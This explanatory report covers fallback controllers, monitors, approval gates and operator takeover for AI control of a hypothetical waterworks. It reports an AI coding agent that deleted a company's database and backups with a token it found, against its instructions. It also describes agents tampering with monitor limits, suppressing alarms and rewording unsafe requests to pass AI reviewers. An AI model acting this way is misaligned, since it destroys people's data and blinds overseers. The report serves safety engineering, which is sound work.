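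*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The researchers calculated beforehand which positions and headings the fallback could recover from on bends of different sharpness. While the robot drove, the monitor predicted the result of the next command and checked whether the fallback could recover from it on the bends ahead. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The system stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a machine-learning controller drove the real robot.

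The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it did so as soon as the tank's reading fell below 9.75 m, the AI and the fallback might alternate every few minutes and wear out the valve. The wide gap between 1 and 0.1 on the pendulum's index prevented this kind of repeated switching. Returning control is less urgent at the waterworks than with the pendulum, so the fallback can stay in control until an operator has found out why the level rose.

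### Dangers outside the limits

A monitor protects only against the dangers in its definition of safety. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions that would make it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of fuel, but would not cause a crash. They ran 108 trials of each method. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving dangers detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, no better than without a monitor. When the monitor also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission, the success rate rose to 73%.

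The better monitor still left more than a quarter of the missions unfinished, even though its designers had specified exactly what counted as success. At the waterworks, a list of safety checks that covered water levels and pressure but omitted chlorine would let the AI poison the town while every check passed. The dangers there are at least few and measurable, unlike those in some other jobs people now give to AI.

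### AI agents that change configurations

AI agents, usually built on large language models, carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software. They might change a firewall rule, update a program or delete files. These are discrete actions, which move a system from one state to another in a single step.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. It finds a backup disk at 95% and sees a folder labelled "active". The agent assumes the folder holds backups still in progress, but it actually holds the only copies that could restore the database. The agent deletes them. The delete command is valid, and the agent has permission to run it.

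A monitor tracking the disks would show an improvement. The database would keep working normally until a disk failed, perhaps months later, and people would discover only then that the data was permanently lost.

The switching rule would have rejected this command if anyone could have applied the rule. It is easy to apply to the tank because the tank's state is a single number and the pipes limit how quickly that number can change. No similar limit applies to how much one command can change a computer system. Whether the new state is recoverable may depend on what a folder's name means or whether another copy exists elsewhere. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate F(x, u) for such a command.

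The problem is harder with several AI agents. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) points out that in telephone networks, one AI may raise data speeds while another saves energy, and their decisions can together degrade the service even if each is acceptable alone. A decision can also become unsafe after passing its checks because something else in the network has changed. Simulating a change beforehand shows its likely effects, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it.

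Simplex can work for AI agents when a trusted calculation can do the same job. In *GURU* (2026), a rules engine chooses between AI agents and verified tools, such as an algorithm that steers clear of other aircraft. Simplex doesn't suit a task like deciding which backups matter, because no such algorithm can do it.

Another approach is to give the AI less authority. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that large models interpret information and suggest plans but never control physical equipment directly. At the waterworks, an agent could suggest a pumping schedule, which the old controllers and the tank's monitor would handle like any other input. This protects the tank well, but it does not help with an agent whose job is to change the software that the controllers run on.

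### Approval gates and reversible actions

An approval gate holds an agent's proposed action until someone or something has judged it. He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. A gate that stops every action may therefore be weaker than one that stops only the dangerous ones.

He and Yu instead send each proposal to a panel of AI reviewers built on different models and assigned different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. The reviewers can read information about the system but can't change it. Riskier proposals need stronger agreement, and some reviewers have a veto. A separate gate carries out the change only after checking the reviewers' signed votes.

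In tests based on 500 invented scenarios, a single AI reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel typically took between 1.5 and 4 seconds, depending on the risk. This is a large improvement, and for many office systems it may be enough. But the results exclude ambiguous cases, which are the ones where a reviewer is most likely to go wrong. An agent that kept rewording an unsafe request would also have about an even chance of approval after 230 attempts, if each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance:

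1 − 0.997²³⁰ ≈ 0.5

The attempts would not be independent, because an agent could learn from each refusal and improve its chances. The reviewers may also make the same mistakes, since they all read the same evidence. Text planted in a log file to deceive the first agent could deceive them too.

Fixed rules are less flexible but easier to check. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing AI advice in chemical plants that judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. An AI might correctly identify a cooling failure and still recommend a step that breaks a procedure or exceeds its authority. Failing any essential check disqualifies the action. The AI can also pass by recommending that operators wait, verify a reading or call someone more senior. Misra and colleagues say their method does not provide the formal guarantees of runtime assurance.

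Reversible actions come closest to replacing the recoverable set. If an agent may take only actions that someone can undo, and the undo procedure works, then the state after each action is recoverable without anyone having to predict everything the action might do. The waterworks could, for example, save the old configuration before each change and restore it automatically after ten minutes unless an operator confirms the new one.

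The undo must finish before harm occurs, and it must reverse the harm that matters. Restoring yesterday's chlorine setting does not treat water that has already left the plant, and closing a firewall does not retrieve stolen data. Belter and Głąbowski note that some telephone networks undo a configuration only after performance has dropped. Finding a mistake this way is tolerable when it drops a call, but not when it contaminates a reservoir. The agent must also be unable to delete the saved configuration, and later changes must not make it useless, since ten changes that are each reversible may be impossible to reverse together.

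The waterworks could sort an agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them in time:

| Proposed action | Can someone undo it before harm? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the maintenance schedule | Usually | Allow it and keep a log |
| Change a pump's target speed | Yes, while the plant is in the recoverable set | Allow it under the automatic monitor |
| Update the AI's own settings | Yes, if staff have tested the saved version | Restore the old version unless an operator confirms |
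| Delete backups or open a firewall | Often not | Require a person's approval and keep a copy the agent can't reach |
| Change the monitor, the old controllers or the alarms | Not reliably, because the change could disable recovery itself | Block the agent completely |

The last row matters most because an agent with access to the monitor could change 9.75 m to 10.75 m in one command. The tank would look normal and the monitor would report no fault. The parts in that row belong inside the certification boundary, so people should change them only under re-entry control.

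## Keeping the fallback from failing together with the AI

Blocking an agent from the monitor and the old controllers removes one way for trouble to spread from the AI to its fallback. But a single event, such as a power cut, a drifting sensor or a stolen password, could still disable both at once. This is called a common-cause failure.

A fallback is independent of the AI if it is no more likely to fail when the AI has failed than at any other time. Suppose the old controllers at the waterworks fail to take over 1% of the time. If they are independent, they still fail only 1% of the time when the AI is down, which is the only time the town needs them.

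Suppose also that the AI fails twice a year. A later section deals with where a figure like the 1% comes from. With independent failures, the number of unprotected failures a year, when neither system works, is

2 × 0.01 = 0.02

or one in 50 years. Now suppose that a tenth of the AI's failures also disable the old controllers. In the other nine-tenths, the controllers still have their own 1% chance of failing:

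2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.218

That is one unprotected failure about every five years. The table varies the two percentages.

| Share of AI failures that also disable the fallback | Chance that the fallback fails for its own reasons | Years between unprotected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 1% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 1% | 25 |
| 0% | 1% | 50 |

Making the controllers ten times as dependable adds about four months to the time between failures, while halving the shared causes adds almost four years. Even a perfect fallback would give only five years between failures if a tenth of AI failures still took it down too. Removing shared causes therefore comes first, and improving the fallback becomes equally worthwhile only when the first two columns are about equal.

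The waterworks' staff could easily miss the problem in their records. The AI would fail about ten times in five years, and even with a tenth of its failures also disabling the fallback, the town would have a 32% chance (0.891¹⁰) of getting through all ten without harm. Staff therefore have to look for shared causes instead of relying on the records.

### A second copy or a different design

Redundancy means having a second copy of something. If the waterworks runs the same AI on two servers, it can lose either server and carry on. But both copies would respond to the same misleading readings in the same way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this a common-mode failure, in which systems fail the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design.

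Diversity means doing the job with a different design. The old controllers follow fixed rules that engineers wrote years before anyone trained the AI, so they can't share a flaw that came from its training. *GURU* reports that in the nuclear industry's experience with digital control, the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use diverse designs. The paper also warns that a second AI model checking the first often has a similar training history and the same blind spots.

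A fallback with a different design can still fail together with the AI if both depend on the same things. Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) argue in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that splitting an AI system into separate modules does not establish that the modules are independent. Engineers must also analyse the sensors, hardware, data and software tools that the modules share. A separately developed fallback controller needs the same analysis.

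### The Newark outages

In July 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, moved control of the airspace around Newark airport from Long Island to Philadelphia. The computers that process Newark's radar data stayed in New York and sent the data to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines. At a press conference in May 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Newark Air Traffic Update*, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called this link "redundant and diverse".

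The main data line for controllers handling Newark airspace failed on 28 April 2025. Flying's *Duffy Requests Audit of FAA Handling of Newark Airspace* reports that the Transportation Department blamed a burnt copper wire. An FAA official told senators that the backup line "did not kick in like it was designed to do", according to Bloomberg Government's *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage* (2025). Controllers lost their radar displays for about 90 seconds and radio contact with pilots for a shorter time.

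Duffy explained that data reached Philadelphia faster than the old equipment there could accept it, so the system had to slow it down. When the first line failed and the feed switched to the backup, the system did not slow the data enough, and the overloaded backup failed too. The lines were out for about 30 seconds, and the displays took another minute to restart. A technician testing the backup by itself might have found nothing wrong, because the overload occurred during the switch.

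The same thing happened at about 3:55 a.m. on 9 May. That night the FAA installed a software update. When the main line failed again on 11 May, the backup worked, but the controllers still stopped traffic for 45 minutes because they had seen it fail twice. WHYY's *FAA extends flight limits at Newark airport into June* reports a fourth outage later that month, which cut off the radio for two seconds but left the radar working.

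The FAA (2025) promised three new data connections and a temporary backup system. It also planned to set up radar processing in Philadelphia, so that controllers there would no longer depend on a feed from New York. The new connections add redundancy, but only local processing removes that dependence. An inspector general later audited the transfer of controllers from Long Island to Philadelphia. *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that the audit drew no clear link between the transfer and the 2025 blackouts, but that telecommunications outages at Philadelphia had risen 28% since the relocation.

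Philadelphia lost both lines again on 21 September 2026, this time for hours. According to *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights* (Funk, 2026), a switch on the main line failed, and the FAA then discovered that railway construction workers had cut the backup cable. Because the faults were separate, more separation between the lines would not have helped much, but checking the backup could have revealed the cut before the switch failed.

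### Tracing what the AI and the fallback share

Engineers can look for shared causes with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a harmful event and works down to the faults that could produce it. At the waterworks, the event at the top might be "nothing is controlling the chlorine dose". One branch lists whatever could stop the AI, and the other lists whatever could stop the old controllers. Any item that appears on both branches can cause the event alone. In the notation of sets, if A is a fault in the AI, B a fault in the old controllers and S a fault in something they share, then

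(A ∪ S) ∩ (B ∪ S) = S ∪ (A ∩ B)

The AI and its fallback can fail together if an item they share fails or if two separate faults occur at once. The fault tree is only as complete as the lists of dependencies used to build it, and people tend to stop tracing dependencies too early. For example, a branch that ends with "the controllers need power" is unfinished until someone has identified the breaker.

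| Shared item | How one event could disable both | How to trace it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A chlorine sensor drifts, and both systems dose wrongly | Follow each reading back to the instrument and the pipe that supplies its water sample |
| Power | A breaker trips and cuts off the AI's server and the controllers | Follow each cable back to its breaker, battery and generator |
| Networks | A flood of data blocks commands from both systems | Map the route of every fallback command, including the one that switches control |
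| Login rights | An intruder or an AI agent uses one account to change both | List everything the AI's accounts can change or delete, whatever their intended purpose |
| Cloud supplier | The supplier suspends the account that runs the AI and holds the controllers' settings | Find out what the fallback has to load or look up online when it starts |
| Maintenance staff | A technician calibrates both systems' sensors with the same bad test solution | Compare work orders for the same people, tools, spare parts and dates |
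| Alarm filtering | The AI suppresses the alarm that would have revealed its own failure | Follow each alarm from the sensor to the operator, and note whether it passes through the AI |

The last row is easy to overlook because the filter looks like a convenience that saves the operator time when one fault in a plant sets off a long string of alarms. But the operator may then have no other way to learn that the chlorine is low. Alarms for chlorine, pressure and reservoir level should reach the control room directly, even if the AI also sorts them.

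Drawings also don't always show which parts are physically close together. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines near it. At the waterworks, the AI's cable and the controllers' cable might run through the same trench, where one digger could cut both. Somebody has to walk the routes to check for this.

Placing systems far apart doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently either. On 13 November 2026, a flood of data on the FAA's network disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and traces the excess traffic to one site in Texas and one in Arkansas. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for almost five hours. Some radar and radio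 kept working, and all roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

The centres also shared a contractor, L3Harris, which ran the network and had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. Afterwards the FAA disabled the function involved on the routers where the problem began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones. A contractor that configures equipment the same way at every site can repeat a mistake at all of them.

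### An agent that deleted the data and the backups

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder described the incident in a post written before anyone had recovered the data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

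The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a mismatch between login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete databases. The command deleted the backups along with the data. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning customers came to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings.

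Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms that Railway recovered the data. Crane wrote that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data, but Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps disaster copies at another site. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so the surviving copy did not help the people at the rental desks that Saturday. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* also describes a 30-hour outage.

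Two protections failed to stop the command. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the agent used a direct software interface that had no delay. By Crane's account, the agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested. He also mentions a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent deleted files after its user told it to stop. Because agents can ignore instructions, a fallback must work even when the AI doesn't follow them.

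Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. In Railway's forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, the company says it is also separating backups from volumes. A user in the thread suggests keeping backups in another Railway storage service, but points out that deleting the whole project would delete those too, after the 48 hours. Staff at the waterworks need to search the AI's machines for forgotten passwords to keep the old controllers' saved settings out of the AI's reach. Checking a list of the accounts the AI is supposed to use is not enough, because such a list would not have included Crane's token.

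### When one supplier fails for everyone

A month later, Railway's own services failed from a shared cause. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes how this took down services in three hosting environments, although only one belonged to Google. Programs on Railway's own machines and on Amazon's cloud kept running, but the network relied on a system at Google to locate them. Once the saved routes expired, nobody could reach the programs.

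Railway had tested that system against the loss of several machines, but the suspension removed all of them at once. Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, but disks, computers and networks each had to recover separately, and the disruption lasted about eight hours. GitHub, which Railway's customers use to log in and store code, then received so many repeated requests that it began limiting them, which blocked some logins.

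A failure at the supplier of a widely used AI model could create a similar surge among its customers. Suppose 100 waterworks use the same model and rely on the same contractor, which has five crews that can run a plant by hand. Each AI fails twice a year, for a day each time. If the failures are independent, an average of 0.55 plants need a crew on any day, and the chance that more than five do is about 1 in 42,000. If the model fails at all 100 plants on the same day, 95 of them don't get a crew.

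Each of the 100 recovery plans might look sound on its own, even if many rely on the same outside help. To catch this, a regulator would have to add up the promises that contractors, equipment suppliers and rival AI companies have made to different customers. San Francisco's power cut exposed the same weakness when one small group of remote helpers served a whole fleet of cars. The waterworks would not have to queue for its old controllers, because they are in its own cabinets and serve nobody else.

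### Why plants separate protection from control

Chemical and nuclear plants have long kept the control system, which runs the process from minute to minute, separate from the protection system, which shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit. Control system failure is one of the main events the protection system exists to handle. If the two systems share a part, the failure of that part can both create a danger and disable the protection against it.

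In the small tank at the waterworks, a level sensor that sticks at a low reading would give both the AI and the monitor the same false information. If the sensor sticks once in ten years, the pump room floods that often. A float switch with its own wiring could also close the valve when rising water lifts the float. If the switch fails one time in a hundred, independently of the sensor, a stuck sensor floods the room only about once in a thousand years. The monitor and the float switch still share the valve, so neither can stop the water if it jams.

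Separation also lets engineers adjust the controls, or the vendor update the AI, without changing the protection system. American nuclear regulations require this separation, but they allow a shared part if the protection system would still meet its requirements without that part.

An AI can take over control without changing this arrangement. When one did so at Yokkaichi, the plant kept its interlocks and emergency shut-off devices. The separation weakens if the plant later lets the vendor extend the AI's control to the trip limits, perhaps to avoid needless shutdowns. The AI can safely read the protection system's measurements over a one-way link, but it should have no way to send anything back.

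### What separation costs

Full separation would mean buying two of everything, which few towns could afford, and it can also create new faults. L3Harris blamed the November outage on two incompatible types of router, a problem that got worse when one circuit changed from copper to fibre (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The head of the FAA told Congress that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre line (AP, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026). In both accounts, a recent equipment change disrupted a network that much of the country's air traffic control depended on.

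This is a good argument against mixing designs that have to work closely together, but a weaker one against the float switch, which exchanges no messages with the AI or the monitor and so has little to be incompatible with. Diversity is safest where the two systems have the fewest connections. Some extra work is unavoidable, since two chlorine sensors will sometimes disagree and an operator will have to test a sample by hand to find out which is right. However, the disagreement alerts the operator to a problem that would have gone unnoticed with one sensor.

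The waterworks can also separate the fallback from the AI in stages. Suppose half of their shared failures come from the chlorine sensor and a fifth from login rights. Giving the old controllers their own sensor would cut shared failures from 10% to 5% of all AI failures and raise the time between unprotected failures from 4.6 to 8.4 years. Restricting the AI's accounts as well would raise it to nearly 13 years. Neither step requires a second plant. Once shared failures fall below about 1% of all AI failures, the fallback's own faults matter more than the remaining shared causes, and the money is better spent on fixing those faults.

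Separating the fallback from the AI is probably cheapest before the AI takes control. Duffy argued that the FAA should have moved Newark's radar processing to Philadelphia before it moved the controllers. Nationwide repairs are slower and far more expensive. Congress has given the FAA $12.5 billion to modernise air traffic control, and by May 2026 the agency had replaced about half of its 5,170 old copper lines, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026).

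The waterworks can't duplicate some things at a reasonable price. The AI, the old controllers and the operators all depend on the same river, filters and main to the reservoir. If that main bursts, switching control of the pumps won't help. The town then depends on the water already in the reservoir, which flows downhill without electricity, a network or a password.

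## Whether operators can take over in time

The reservoir can supply the town for several hours. If the AI and the old controllers have both failed, operators have that long to bring the plant under manual control. Even with full authority to take over, they may not manage it in time if they learn of the failure too late or the valves are too far away.

Laws and policies mostly deal with authority. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise the EU's AI Act as requiring that the people who oversee high-risk systems in critical infrastructure have the necessary competence, training and authority. They add that such rules rarely go into operational detail. They would give an AI more autonomy only where people can monitor it, interrupt it and take back control in time. A plant can check this only if it knows how many minutes operators need to take over and how many they will have.

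### The time margin

To take over, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to take control and act. Acting includes travelling to the equipment and checking that the action worked. The time margin is what remains after all this:

time margin = time available before harm − time people need to take over

Suppose the chlorine sensor at the waterworks drifts and the AI starts to underdose. The old controllers and the automatic monitor use the same sensor, so neither helps. The undertreated water will reach the first customers in 360 minutes. Operators have to isolate this water and start dosing by hand before then.

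| Step | Minutes by day | Minutes at night |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, from a routine sample tested by hand | 40 | 40 |
| Diagnose the fault and decide to take over | 60 | 120 |
| Travel to the valves and dosing equipment | 90 | 180 |
| Act, and check the result | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 220 | 370 |
| Time margin | 140 | −10 |

Diagnosis takes longer at night because the only operator on shift has nobody to consult and other alarms to answer. Travel takes longer because that operator can't leave the control room and has to wait for a colleague to drive in from home. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the water reaches customers ten minutes before the takeover is complete, so the waterworks can't guarantee recovery at night.

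Noticing may also take longer than forty minutes. If it took three hours, the daytime margin would be zero and the night margin would be minus 150 minutes.

### How nuclear regulators credit a manual action

Owners of American nuclear plants have often wanted to rely on people where the rules call for equipment. Fire rules require owners to protect the equipment that shuts down the reactor, and one accepted method is a barrier that resists fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, a widely used barrier material proved inadequate. Some owners compensated by planning to have operators work valves by hand, without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 2002 the NRC told the industry that these unapproved plans broke the rules.

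The NRC then considered allowing such actions under set criteria. NIRS, a campaign group that opposed the idea, says most of the more than 400 public comments also opposed it. The NRC dropped the rule change because it would not have reduced requests for exemptions by much. It kept the criteria in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a guide for its own reviewers.

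Under the guide, an action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available. One success in three attempts is enough to show feasibility. To be reliable, the action must also have a high success rate when different crews repeat it under somewhat varying conditions.

The owner first calculates the time available, from the alarm or other cue until harm occurs. The owner then estimates how long people need to diagnose the problem, fetch tools, travel, act and confirm the result. Next, a randomly selected crew demonstrates the action with minimum staffing, and the owner should not rely on the action until a demonstration has succeeded. The people who carry it out can't have another job, such as firefighting, at the same time.

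The owner also has to allow for conditions that the demonstration leaves out. The NRC guide mentions locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, and people who are on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. In 2004, an expert panel considered how much extra time would cover such things. Its results suggested having twice the demonstrated time available, though the guide presents this as an example, not a rule.

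The NRC measures time from the cue, which works for a fire that sets off a detector. An AI failure may produce no cue, so the waterworks has to measure from the fault and include the time it takes someone to notice. By day, 320 minutes are left once someone has noticed. The remaining steps take 180 minutes, and the panel's standard requires double that, or 360 minutes. The takeover therefore falls 40 minutes short of the standard, even though it appears to have more than two hours to spare.

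NRC (2016) also accepts a margin long enough to recover from the worst single mistake an operator could plausibly make. If that mistake were driving to the wrong site and it added 90 minutes, the daytime takeover would take 310 minutes and pass. The waterworks would have to justify whichever method it chose, and the stricter one is safer until it has timed its own crews.

This later guidance covers manual actions in general, including those that back up a digital protection system whose software has failed, which is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to an AI failure. The owner has to time every crew on a realistic simulator of its plant, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. If the margin is under about 30 minutes, NRC staff review the case more closely. If people can't do the job reliably in time, the owner should consider automating it.

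The American Nuclear Society's industry standard *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) applies similar reasoning to plant design. It uses time tests to determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or an automatic system must. It also allows an operator to perform the action only if one error in one manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

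The intervals in the standard are minimum times that designers must allow, and GlobalSpec's summary of the 1994 edition says they are not a basis for estimating how long operators actually take. The basis for the intervals was also disputed. Powers, who chaired the NRC's advisory committee, wrote that its concern that the standard needed an adequate review remained unresolved. The NRC guidance warns that the intervals were validated on analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the times.

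NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes nuclear plant owners who relied on operators to act in time without enough proof that they could. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the owner changed the procedure for switching the source of emergency cooling water, which left operators 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. The simulator used to test crews could not reproduce the failure of one important valve, so the tests left out the extra steps this failure would require. The owner's analysis also ignored possible operator mistakes.

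Operators at Prairie Island in Minnesota would need time to shut off some cooling loads after an earthquake. The owner assumed they would have that time because a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable for at least an hour. The NRC took enforcement action. A waterworks could make the same error by calculating its 360 minutes from average flow, because water travels faster when demand is high.

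Proof of this kind takes work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one nuclear plant's evaluation of its manual actions in a fire, is 98 pages long. The waterworks has far fewer actions to assess, but it would still have to run and time a takeover at night, with one person in the control room and a colleague called from home.

### People who only supervise

A crew that knows a test is coming will probably respond faster than one that has spent months watching an AI work well. People who supervise an automated system are slower to detect its failures and to work out what to do, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley attributes the problem partly to lost skill, which the next section covers, and partly to lost situation awareness. She defines situation awareness as perceiving what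 is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Supervisors lose this awareness as they check less carefully, get less feedback and take in information passively.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task with different levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. In a talk, Endsley summarised results for ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. In normal operation, people did better when the computer carried out the actions. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if they had been lining up tasks in advance for the computer to carry out. A manager who chose a level of automation based on its results in normal operation could therefore choose one that makes takeover slow. The experiment can't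 show how many minutes operators would need to take over at a waterworks, where a shift lasts hours and failures may be years apart.

Endsley's account of a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how long operators can take to notice and understand a problem before they correct it. The highly experienced crew entered "R" into the flight computer to select the Rozo radio beacon, which was labelled "R" on their map. In the computer's database, "R" was a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. More than a minute passed before the crew noticed. They spent several more minutes trying to understand what had happened, then turned back towards their course while still descending. The ground-proximity alarm sounded, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

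The crew could have flown the aircraft by hand at any moment. They used up the time noticing and diagnosing the problem, and they solved the problem with the aircraft's direction without recognising that its height was more urgent. The night operator could likewise spend an hour investigating a strange pump speed while underdosed water moves towards the town.

Driving studies distinguish between taking control and controlling well. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers of highly automated cars may need about 15 seconds to take back control, and as many as 40 before the car is fully stable. At 30 metres a second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels 450 metres in 15 seconds and 1.2 kilometres in 40. These figures are some years old and cars have changed, but Schwarz also cites a study in which drivers using automation reacted significantly later to a critical event than drivers in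 manual control. At the waterworks, stabilising the car corresponds to steadying the chlorine within its limits, which a timed drill would not measure if it ended when the operator first touched the valve.

Having too little to do may also slow operators down. The NRC guidance says operators perform best with a moderate workload, and it names too little work as a concern in highly automated plants. The night operator may have almost nothing to do for weeks and then more than can be done in ten minutes.

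### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots as the fallback for MCAS, a new automatic system on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault and begin to counter it within about four seconds.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but the tests reproduced only the nose-down movement. They did not simulate the failed sensor, which would also shake the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

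False sensor readings activated MCAS on a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on one from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to Kaji and Kerley (2019), in *'FAA culture needs to change,' lawmaker asserts ahead of 737 MAX hearing*. The sensor was a shared cause of failure because it made MCAS act wrongly and also confused the pilots who were supposed to correct it.

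After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be as many as 15 more over the life of the fleet. AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019) reports that the agency still believed an emergency directive was enough and did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash. The directive specified which procedure pilots should use, which could shorten diagnosis but did not show that crews could finish the procedure in time. The second crew switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface, as the procedure required, but then found that adjusting the surface by hand was not working.

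Endsley told Congress that the aircraft's design and certification had not followed human factors standards, according to Newswise. The nuclear rules would probably have exposed the problem earlier, because they require tests with the actual failure and with every crew that might face it. Airlines could not test every pilot this way, but Boeing and the FAA could have tested a varied sample with all the warnings sounding.

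### Oversight that moves the blame

Some critics think human oversight routinely fails in this way. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. On this view, the requirement does harm because it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency that adopted it blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

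The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that employee a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. The night operator at the waterworks is in this position. An inquiry would find someone on duty with a switch to turn off the AI and full authority to use it, and might overlook that the takeover needed 370 minutes and the operator had 360.

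Green's argument applies less well to plants than to the government decisions he studied. An official who reviews an algorithm's prediction about a defendant can't check it by measurement, but an operator at a water plant can test the water. Operators also have procedures and physical limits to work from. These advantages don't help an operator who has no time to use them, and they don't prevent unfair blame.

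Green would require agencies to show evidence that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. The NRC has much the same rule for manual actions. His objection applies strongly to a waterworks that has only named its night operator as the fallback, and much less to one that has timed the takeover with each of its crews. If the timing shows that the takeover can't succeed, the managers who kept the AI running at night anyway are responsible.

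### Giving people enough time

People are most useful as a fallback when they have plenty of time. In 1982, NRC staff were considering which operator actions to automate, and NRC's *Item B-17* records the failure rates they assumed:

| Who or what responds | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Trained operators, in the stressful first phase | 1 in 100 |
| Trained operators, in the calmer later phase | 1 in 1,000 |
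| Automatic safety controls | 1 in 10,000 |

The staff did not measure these rates, and they said their analysis had very large uncertainties. Their order is still plausible, and it supports using automatic equipment first and people later. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, citing better training, simulators and emergency procedures.

A second chlorine sensor with its own alarm would be an obvious improvement at the waterworks. If it cut the time to notice from 40 minutes to five, the night takeover would take 335 minutes, leaving a margin of 25 minutes. That is still below the 30 minutes at which the NRC looks more closely, and one wrong turn on the drive could use it up.

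The second sensor would help more if it also stopped the pumps automatically within ten minutes, before any underdosed water reached the reservoir. The 360-minute deadline would no longer apply, and operators would not need to diagnose the fault before starting manual operation. They would instead have to start supplying treated water before the reservoir ran low. By day, travel and action take 120 minutes, just within the two hours that the waterworks' specification allows for starting manual operation. At night they take 210 minutes, which would still miss the specification, although nobody would have drunk underdosed water.

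The extra 90 minutes come out of the reservoir. If it holds eight hours' supply when the pumps stop, the town uses 3.5 hours' worth during the night takeover, and the waterworks keeps two for fighting fires. The remaining 2.5 hours' worth, with output at 70% of normal and demand cut to 80%, lasts

2.5 ÷ (0.8 − 0.7) = 25 hours

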